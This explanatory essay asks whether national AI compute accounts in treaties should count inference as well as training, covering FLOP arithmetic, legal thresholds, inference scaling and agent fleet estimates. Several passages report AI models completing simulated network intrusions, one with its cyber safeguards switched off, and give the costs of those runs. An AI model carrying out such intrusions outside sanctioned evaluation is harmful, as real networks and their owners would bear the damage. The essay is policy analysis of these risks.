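# Counting inference compute in national AI risk accounting

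## What a national compute account measures, and why it starts with training

A national compute account is a proposed record of how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) each country holds or uses. It would be used to divide duties under an international agreement, so that countries that contribute more to AI risk accept more inspection and reporting, or tighter limits on development. No AI treaty in force includes such an account. The closest precedents are domestic laws that set computing thresholds for AI models, which count the operations used to make a model. There is much less agreement on whether a national compute account should also count the operations used to run the model afterwards.

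Scaling states' duties to their contribution to a problem is an old idea in environmental law. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol turned that principle into emission limits for industrialised countries only. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. If a handful of countries host nearly all the work that could cause a global catastrophe, identical duties for every signatory would burden states that add almost nothing to the danger and give them a reason not to join. But a country's share of AI risk, unlike its emissions, has no unit of measurement, so a treaty would need a proxy.

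Computing power, or "compute", is the usual candidate for a national account to measure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared it with the other inputs to AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are out, and talent is hard to compare between countries. Chips are physical objects with published specifications, so inspectors can count them, and whoever holds them can refuse access to others. Very few firms make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the lithography machines TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared. Compute also tracks capability, as models improve in a fairly regular way when developers use more operations to train them,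 a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

Some of these reasons apply to chips and others to training runs. Inspectors can count chips, and a few firms control them, but the same chip can help train a model one month and serve customers the next. The link with capability applies to one use of chips, the training run. Sastry and colleagues treated the hardware someone holds and the operations that went into a given model as separate quantities with separate regulatory uses. A treaty text that refers only to "compute" doesn't specify which of the two it means.

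### Amounts, rates and stocks

Training produces a model. A developer passes a very large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and keeps correcting them until the network predicts the data well. Inference is running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, a person or program supplies input, and the model produces output one token (about three-quarters of an English word) at a time.

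Engineers measure the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. FLOP is an amount. FLOP/s, with a stroke, is the rate at which a chip gets through them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case: an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. (That assumes full rated speed throughout, which real workloads don't reach.)

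A stock is the set of chips a country has at one moment. It is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. An H100 manages roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision usual in training. If a country has 10,000 H100s and they average 40% of that speed, they can perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The stock limits how much computation is possible, but it doesn't show whether the chips were used to train a model or answer questions, or sat idle. An account could record any of the three quantities, and a country could rank high on one and low on another.

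The term "inference compute" is also ambiguous. The Institute for Law & AI article uses it for the operations behind a single response, which matter for how good that response is. Here it means the total over all responses, which a national account would need because the total matters for how much work the models do.

### When use overtakes training

Two approximations turn a model's specifications into FLOP. Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing a given token (in designs called mixtures of experts, most parameters sit out any one token). Let D be the number of tokens the developer trains on. Then:

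- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for every token

The 2 comes from the network's forward pass, in which each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training needs the same forward pass, then a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or about four operations per active parameter, which brings the total for training to about six.

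Training a model with 100 billion active parameters (N = 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (D = 1.5 × 10^13) requires 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10,000 chips above would finish the run in about 26 days. Each token the model then processes takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so inference compute matches training compute after 4.5 × 10^13 tokens, or 3D. The size of the model cancels out, so under these approximations the crossover depends only on the amount of training data. At 10^12 tokens a day, inference reaches the crossover after 45 days and totals 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP after a year, about eight times the training compute.

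The formulas are rough, and some of what they omit matters more for inference than for training:

- **Long inputs.** To produce a token, a model also looks back over the earlier ones, and the cost of doing so grows with the length of the text. For a model with the published dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters in 96 layers), the looking back costs as much as the 2N term once there are about 75,000 earlier tokens. Newer designs reduce this cost by varying amounts.
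- **Stored inputs.** The 2N applies to tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Providers often store the processed form of a long prompt and reuse it, so a token count taken from customers' bills can overstate the arithmetic.
- **Chip time.** Producing text one token at a time often leaves a chip waiting on its memory. A FLOP of inference therefore tends to occupy more chip time than a FLOP of training, and an account in chip-hours would give inference a larger share than an account in FLOP.
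- **Everything before the final run.** The 6ND figure covers one pass through the training data as planned. It excludes failed runs, experiments and the generation of training data by other models.

In the example, this may move the crossover by some weeks in either direction. A treaty in which a few percentage points decide a country's duties would need a more accurate estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes a second method, which starts from the hardware and how long it ran. It suggests checking declared figures by comparing the two methods' results. This works well for one long run on one cluster, but for inference someone would have to repeat the check at every data centre that serves the model.

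### The thresholds in law

Three measures have made training compute a legal trigger for general-purpose models.

| Measure | Threshold | What the total includes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Training | Revoked in January 2025 |
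| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Signed September 2025, effective January 2026 |

The European rule has the most force behind it. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, consolidated to 27 July 2026), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore belongs to the class of models with systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million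 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change the 10^25 threshold.

The example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is just below the European threshold. It would stay below it after a year of processing a trillion tokens a day, even though the computation spent on training and running it would have reached 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act does take some account of use, because the Commission can also designate a model by decision, and the criteria it must consider include the number of business users and end users. But these are counts of customers, and a single customer can run a very large number of agents. The European total includes inference only when a developer uses it to generate training data, and then as part of the computation used to make the next model.

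President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers above its threshold to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on taking office. A second requirement is more relevant to a national account. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if it was in one data centre with fast connections between the chips. That rate is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and a cluster running at that speed could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Heim and Koessler point out that this kind of requirement applies to possession alone, so it covers machines that run models as well as machines that train them. The order's drafters meant it to identify places where large training runs could happen, and it would have identified inference capacity only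 incidentally.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a first bill with a 10^26 threshold, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, but training compute determines which models the law covers, and no amount of inference triggers an obligation.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them places an obligation on inference. The comparison did not include SB 53, but its trigger is not based on inference either.

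### Why the drafters chose training

A national compute account starts with training mainly because of timing. Developers have to budget for a run on tens of thousands of chips, and Heim and Koessler argue that this planning yields a good estimate of training compute before the run begins. A regulator can then ask for protection against theft during training, and for evaluations before anyone outside the company can use the model. No such estimate exists for inference, because its volume depends on what customers do after release. A threshold on inference compute would usually take effect when millions of people were already using the model.

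The second reason is that a training run has an owner and an end. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes development as a "one-time task" that happens within a closed system, usually a single supercomputer. After release, each response comes from its own copy of the model, which may run on different infrastructure, and developers rarely publish data on how much inference they do. By the same reasoning, Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the training total, because many downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and regulators could not keep measuring it. A cloud provider can confirm the size of a training run without seeing the data or the design of the model. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also spare universities and small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size costs about $70 million in rented chips.

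Sastry and colleagues also argue that regulators cannot hope to find every deployment, least of all after a theft, because a single copy of a model needs little computing power. They add that some harms bear no relation to the scale of use, since one session could yield the design of a new pathogen while using a negligible amount of compute. This is a good argument against treating every token as equally dangerous, but it has less force against counting inference at the scale of whole data centres, which are about as visible as the clusters that train models. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sastry and colleagues call the amount of compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, in deployment as well as in development. The Institute for Law & AI article similarly concedes that more inference compute lets an attacker run many copies in parallel, for instance in cyberattacks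 or disinformation campaigns.

All of these authors were defending a filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. (Lennart Heim co-wrote the paper with Koessler, the one with Sastry and the European study.) Erben and colleagues would set the filter to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which only requires that models above the line are generally more dangerous than models below it. An account that divides duties between states needs a much stronger link between compute and risk, because it treats a country with twice the compute as contributing twice the risk. Heim and Koessler never claimed that. They say training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, and they call the result a very crude proxy because each link is loose.

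The timing argument also weakens. Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics, of which the number of users was the closest to inference. They rated it high for ease of measurement and for difficulty of circumvention. They rated its correlation with risk high for some risks and low for others, while training compute's was only "medium". The main drawback of user numbers was that nobody knows them before release, but a treaty body that settles shares once a year, looking back, could still use them. It would have more trouble with verification, where training compute scored high and user numbers medium, and with deciding which country the inference counts toward when the chips, the developer and the customer are in three different countries.

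The capability argument is also weaker than it was in 2024. Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute has become less closely correlated with capability, partly because developers now let models compute for longer while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this practice threatens the whole approach of setting training-compute thresholds, but also says that including inference in them "would face serious problems".

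## How longer reasoning raises what a model can do

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the quality of its output still depends on how much computation the user lets it use. Inference-time reasoning means letting a model compute for longer on a task or try it many times. If this works well enough, a country could gain a dangerous capability without a training run large enough to appear in an account that counts only training compute.

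### How extra computation becomes a better answer

The simplest method is a longer chain of reasoning. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token (the 2N FLOP above), so a one-token answer gets about the same computation whether the question is hard or easy. If the model writes out intermediate steps, each step adds computation and becomes input for later steps, which can correct earlier ones. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first prominent model trained specifically to do this. Its score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from around 20% to around 80% with about 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) takes those figures from OpenAI's launch chart and warns that the chart's compute axis had no numbers.

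Another method is to make many separate attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success and 150 give 95%. More attempts don't help if the chance on each one is zero. Someone also has to find the successful attempt among the failed ones. For a computer program, a set of tests can do that. Without a check, people usually take the most common answer, which would normally discard a correct answer that turns up 2% of the time.

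Search combines longer chains with multiple attempts. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring procedure rates each partial solution, and the software extends the promising ones. Game programs did this long before language models. IBM's Deep Blue evaluated over a hundred million chess positions a second, while DeepMind's AlphaGo evaluated far fewer because one neural network proposed good moves and another scored the positions (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*). The best human Go players have Elo ratings in the low 3,000s. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), search raised the rating of the final network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, from 3,055, about the level of a professional player, to 5,185.

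### Why checking matters

Go has an exact rule for who has won, but most of the work people want from language models has no equally clear test of success. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it received only confirmation that the answer had been submitted.

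| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

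The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, and 9.3 when it was not. Even the 9.3-point gain is overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then changed it.

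A model can check its own success on some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system it can access. I expect biological designs to be harder to check, because a model cannot test one without a laboratory. This difference may be why some of the clearest measurements of inference scaling come from hacking tests.

AISI and the security company Irregular each ran such tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in AISI's tests each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might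 reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate each doubling adds a little over five points, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens and the five after that another 100 million. Even at the 50-million limit, the average run cost only around $10, and none cost as much as $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a similar result in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. An account that counts only training compute would record the same amount in both cases.

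### The exchange rate with training

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how much training compute extra inference can replace. The study predates reasoning models and covered several techniques, including repeated sampling. As a rule of thumb, each technique could reduce compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), though this varied widely between techniques and domains. Ord's version is that 10 times more inference on a task has about the same effect as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

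Ord, who also wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, then gives a more extreme example. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, "might use 10,000 times more inference" and perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

Ord's example follows from the exchange rate if the rate holds over the whole range. A ten-thousandfold increase in inference compute is four orders of magnitude. If each is worth between half an order and a full order of training compute, the four together are worth between two and four. The small model would then perform like one trained with between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, and 10^27 is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The 2023 rule of thumb is weak support for extending the rate that far, because the example requires inference to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, while a typical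 technique replaced about one.

Ord acknowledges the plateaus and says it takes substantial research to get past them. The evidence that developers are getting past them is that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini. But these are different models with different training, so this doesn't show that a single model could use that much more compute without further training.

The best recent measurement I know of comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It grouped public benchmark results by estimated training compute and output tokens, then compared the top scorers in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25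 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values agree with the 2023 estimate. Extended over three orders of magnitude of training compute, they imply between about 3,000 and 16,000 times more tokens, a range that includes Ord's 10,000.

That extension is the weak part, because the measurement covers one order of magnitude and Ord's example needs three. Scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period in the data, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that these results "slightly undermine" Ord's example. I think that is about right, though the data has two gaps that could make inference look weaker than it is:

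- It leaves out repeated sampling with a check, which is where the gains should be largest.
- It counts tokens instead of FLOP. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, ten times the training gives about 3.2 times the parameters, and each token costs 3.2 times as much. Fourteen times more tokens from the smaller model would then be only about 4.5 times more arithmetic.

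The gain from each additional token also varies by task and by model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model had about nine times the training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found a similar difference between models from different developers. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting multiplied output tokens by 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by 2.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4's score rose by 2.4 points and Gemini's by 23.6.

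Agents can also use many tokens for little gain. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared cheap and expensive runs on programming tasks and found that accuracy rose slightly with cost, then levelled off, while the expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing. Failing runs may simply last longer, so this doesn't prove that a larger budget was useless. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that extra tokens helped agents working to improve other models refine their initial strategy, but didn't lead them to a better one when the task required it.

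In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a real example of a model that falls below the training threshold but performs at the frontier. Its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and it matched the reported performance of o1. This is good evidence that a training threshold can miss a strong model, but weaker evidence for the exchange rate, since o1 also reasons at length and DeepSeek may have gained as much from better training methods.

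Another problem with using any of these rates in a national account is that they describe computation per task, while the account would add up computation over all tasks. A country that serves ten times as many customers with the same compute budget for each uses ten times the inference compute, but its models are no better at any single task. A treaty body therefore can't use the exchange rate to decide how many FLOP of inference to treat as equal to one FLOP of training.

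### Who would buy capability this way

Whether to spend compute on training or inference depends on the number of tasks. Suppose Ord's 10^24 FLOP model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, it has about 11 billion active parameters, and a 1,000-token answer takes 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP. Using ten thousand times more inference means generating 10 million tokens, which takes 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP. Training a larger model with 10^27 FLOP instead would take as much compute as 4.5 billion such tasks. A company with a mass market would do better to train the larger model. Someone who wants ten dangerous questions answered would use more inference, provided the smaller model's performance doesn't plateau first.

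Ord makes the same distinction about stolen models. If good performance requires heavy inference, a thief who wants to run a large service still has to pay most of the cost, so the theft is worth less. But a thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon, can get it from more models than before.

### Two bills

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access. HAWK was not in use, so the attack put no working system at risk.

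A second result, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, cost about the same and took a billion output tokens. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence that it was correct, whereas they could verify the HAWK attack much more easily by running it. The cost of inference doesn't include this human checking, which can take longer than the inference itself.

The cheaper case is more worrying. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

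| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack on a well-defended company would probably cost more, but almost any government and many criminal groups could afford it even at a hundred times the price.

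### What a national total can and can't register

These results give one reason to count inference in a treaty meant to track which states can do the most with AI. A country could run a model that someone else trained, use a lot of compute on each task, and get results that the model would not produce with an ordinary amount. A training-only account would record zero for that country. Ord argues that as more performance comes from inference, it matters less who holds a model's weights (its parameters) and more who has the computing power to run it.

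The same results pose a problem for an account based on total inference. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies that $168 buys about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which the 10,000 H100s of the earlier example could perform in about a minute. The compute implied by the HAWK bill would take the same chips about ten hours. Both times are probably overestimates, because a retail price includes the developer's margin and serving a model uses chips less efficiently than training it.

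No plausible national account of inference would be accurate to the minute, and a state could pay for computation in another country. A state's total inference is therefore a very poor guide to whether it could commit a single grave act. Access to a sufficiently good model with its safeguards off matters far more. The total is a better guide to harms that grow with the number of model copies running.

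Defenders of a training-based count reasonably reply that the most capable systems still need the most training. Ord accepts this, and points out that models with large training runs also benefit from inference scaling. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, lets models use longer outputs productively. It also lets them solve tasks that no amount of inference could have solved before.

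AISI's tests fit this picture. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, an earlier and easier simulated network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens for both. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the harder network is also consistent with this picture. However, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of training compute, because newer models also benefit from better methods and data.

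The reply convinces me about who reaches a capability first, but less about who has it a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In one of its examples, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. If the same trend applied to hacking, the $168 intrusion would cost between $17 and $34 by the end of 2027.

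## How a chip stock becomes a fleet of agents

A single $168 intrusion barely registers in a country's inference total. The total says more about how many such jobs the country could run at the same time. An agent, in this count, is one continuously running session of a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The number of agents a stock of chips can support is

agents running at once = chips used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

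Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has figures for each term. It models Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, on Nvidia's GB200 systems, which hold 72 chips to a rack. One rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second, or 5,600 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a user wants at least 35 tokens a second, which is about 26 words. At that speed, one chip can serve about 160 agents, and 10,000 chips can serve about 1.6 million.

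That result is for short requests, with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Agents usually work with much more text, because each step adds to what the model has to process. Epoch AI ran the same calculation for longer requests, across all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 (roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power). The last two columns apply the formula to Epoch AI's totals.

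| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agents per chip | Agents, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 170 | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 50 | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 4 | 14 million |

The same chips run one-fortieth as many agents when each agent has to read sixteen times as much text. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as typical for coding agents, but says coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand.

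The speed assumed for each agent is also a choice. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel at 10 words a second each. At that speed, the fleets in the table would be about 2.6 times larger but would do no more work in total. Total tokens per second is therefore the more reliable measure, and the number of agents is a way of picturing it. Once a training run ends, the same chips can run a fleet of agents. Davidson expected the chips that trained GPT-5 to be able to run 3 million copies of it.

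### Where memory sets the limit

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In the second, called decoding, it writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the cache for that user's text from memory.

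Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed form Epoch AI assumes. A GB200 rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A single user would therefore get at most about 1,150 tokens a second from the rack's 72 chips, and the chips' arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time. Serving many users together avoids most of this idle time, because each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. For short requests, Epoch AI finds that total output keeps rising until about 870 users share the rack. Beyond that, the arithmetic for prefill is the bottleneck, and adding users only slows down each user's output.

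These are ideal figures. Epoch AI calibrated its model against 111 benchmark runs, which implied that real systems get about 65% of the rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of the rated memory speed. This lowered its estimate for a rack from over 600,000 tokens a second to the 400,000 used above.

The calculation treats each request as new, so for the longest requests the chips process 128,000 tokens to write 1,000. But an agent usually resends nearly the same text at every step, with the latest result added at the end. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of the agents' input repeats earlier text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents in which more than 95%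 of the input is already in the cache.

Caching removes most of the arithmetic in prefill, but not the memory traffic. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache for one agent with 128,000 tokens of text takes about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 2,900 such agents after loading the model. For each agent to generate 35 tokens a second, the rack must read that agent's cache 35 times a second, or 157 gigabytes a second. At 30% of its rated memory speed, the rack can do that for about 1,000 agents, or 14 per chip. Its arithmetic units could handle several times as many.

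Fourteen is higher than the four in the table, and engineers can raise it further with methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI says this can triple decoding speed, which would bring the rack close to the 2,900 agents that fit in its memory. Either way, the speed or size of the memory limits how many agents the rack can run.

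### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

Memory also limits how many AI chips the industry can make. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate that begins with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the type AI chips use, from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI converted those shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, the hardware could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, against 40 for a full-time employee, so each one supplies the hours of 4.2 people. The fleet would therefore match the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

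The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

A treaty body would have to discount these numbers before using them. Construction delays could leave some of the chips without a data centre. The estimate also assumes that all the hardware runs agents, although developers need much of it for research and training. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share to the frontier range gives 7 to 34 million agents. Hours are also an imperfect measure of output, because agents work faster than people and the quality of their work varies. Li and Bye are also unsure whether demand will be high enough to keep such a fleet busy.

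The gap between 33 million and 1.9 billion is the larger problem for accounting. The choice of model alone changes the size of the fleet by a factor of 11 to 58, and an operator can change models in an afternoon. So an inspector who has counted every chip in a country still doesn't know the size of its fleet to within a factor of ten.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by a chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations, relative to the H100's 1,979 trillion per second. This comparison is reasonable for training but can be badly wrong for agents.

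Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China under US export controls, is an extreme case. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 0.15 of an H100. But its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. A million H20s would count as 150,000 H100-equivalents in a country's account. On work limited purely by memory speed, they could match about 1.2 million H100s, eight times the number recorded.

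The average chip is changing in the same direction, though much less sharply. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips is growing 4.1 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for comparing chips on inference that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li combined this index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) and found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The average H100-equivalent could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

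How much this matters depends on how the treaty uses the account. If it caps each state's chip stock, a state could replace old chips with new ones that have the same total in H100-equivalents and run a considerably larger fleet without breaching the cap. The same cap would allow a larger fleet every year unless someone revised it.

If the treaty only divides duties by share, the drift is harmless as long as every state buys a similar mix of chips, since all the totals are wrong by the same factor. If the mixes differ, a state with older chips would carry too large a share of the duties, and one with many H20s too small a share. Export controls that limit arithmetic more tightly than memory would make the second error more common.

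The simplest fix is to record each chip's memory size and memory speed along with its arithmetic speed. Manufacturers publish all three, so this would add almost no work for inspectors. Combining them into one number is harder, because an index like Li's has to assume a typical workload, and a state whose chips scored badly would have good reason to dispute that choice.

### Copies or thinking time

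Longer reasoning makes a model more capable on a given task, and a larger fleet can take on more tasks. Both draw on the same chips. Ord states the trade-off in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*: if the chips are fixed, giving each task 100 times more thinking means running 100 times fewer copies. In symbols, with C for the total inference compute available in some period,

number of tasks × compute per task ≤ C

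The middle row of the table is a fleet of 170 million agents. If the operator makes 100 parallel attempts at every task, the fleet can work on 1.7 million tasks at once. The operator could instead let each agent think 100 times longer. All 170 million would still be running, but they would finish a hundredth as many tasks in a day.

Long chains of thought need even more compute, because each token takes more compute to generate as the preceding text gets longer. Making the chain a hundred times longer could therefore reduce the number of finished tasks by much more than a factor of a hundred, unless the agent discards or summarises its earlier work.

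Running agents faster means the same chips can run fewer of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast relied mostly on specialised inference chips, which makes sense because running each agent faster on a GB200 rack means fewer agents share each fetch of the parameters, so the rack's total output falls.

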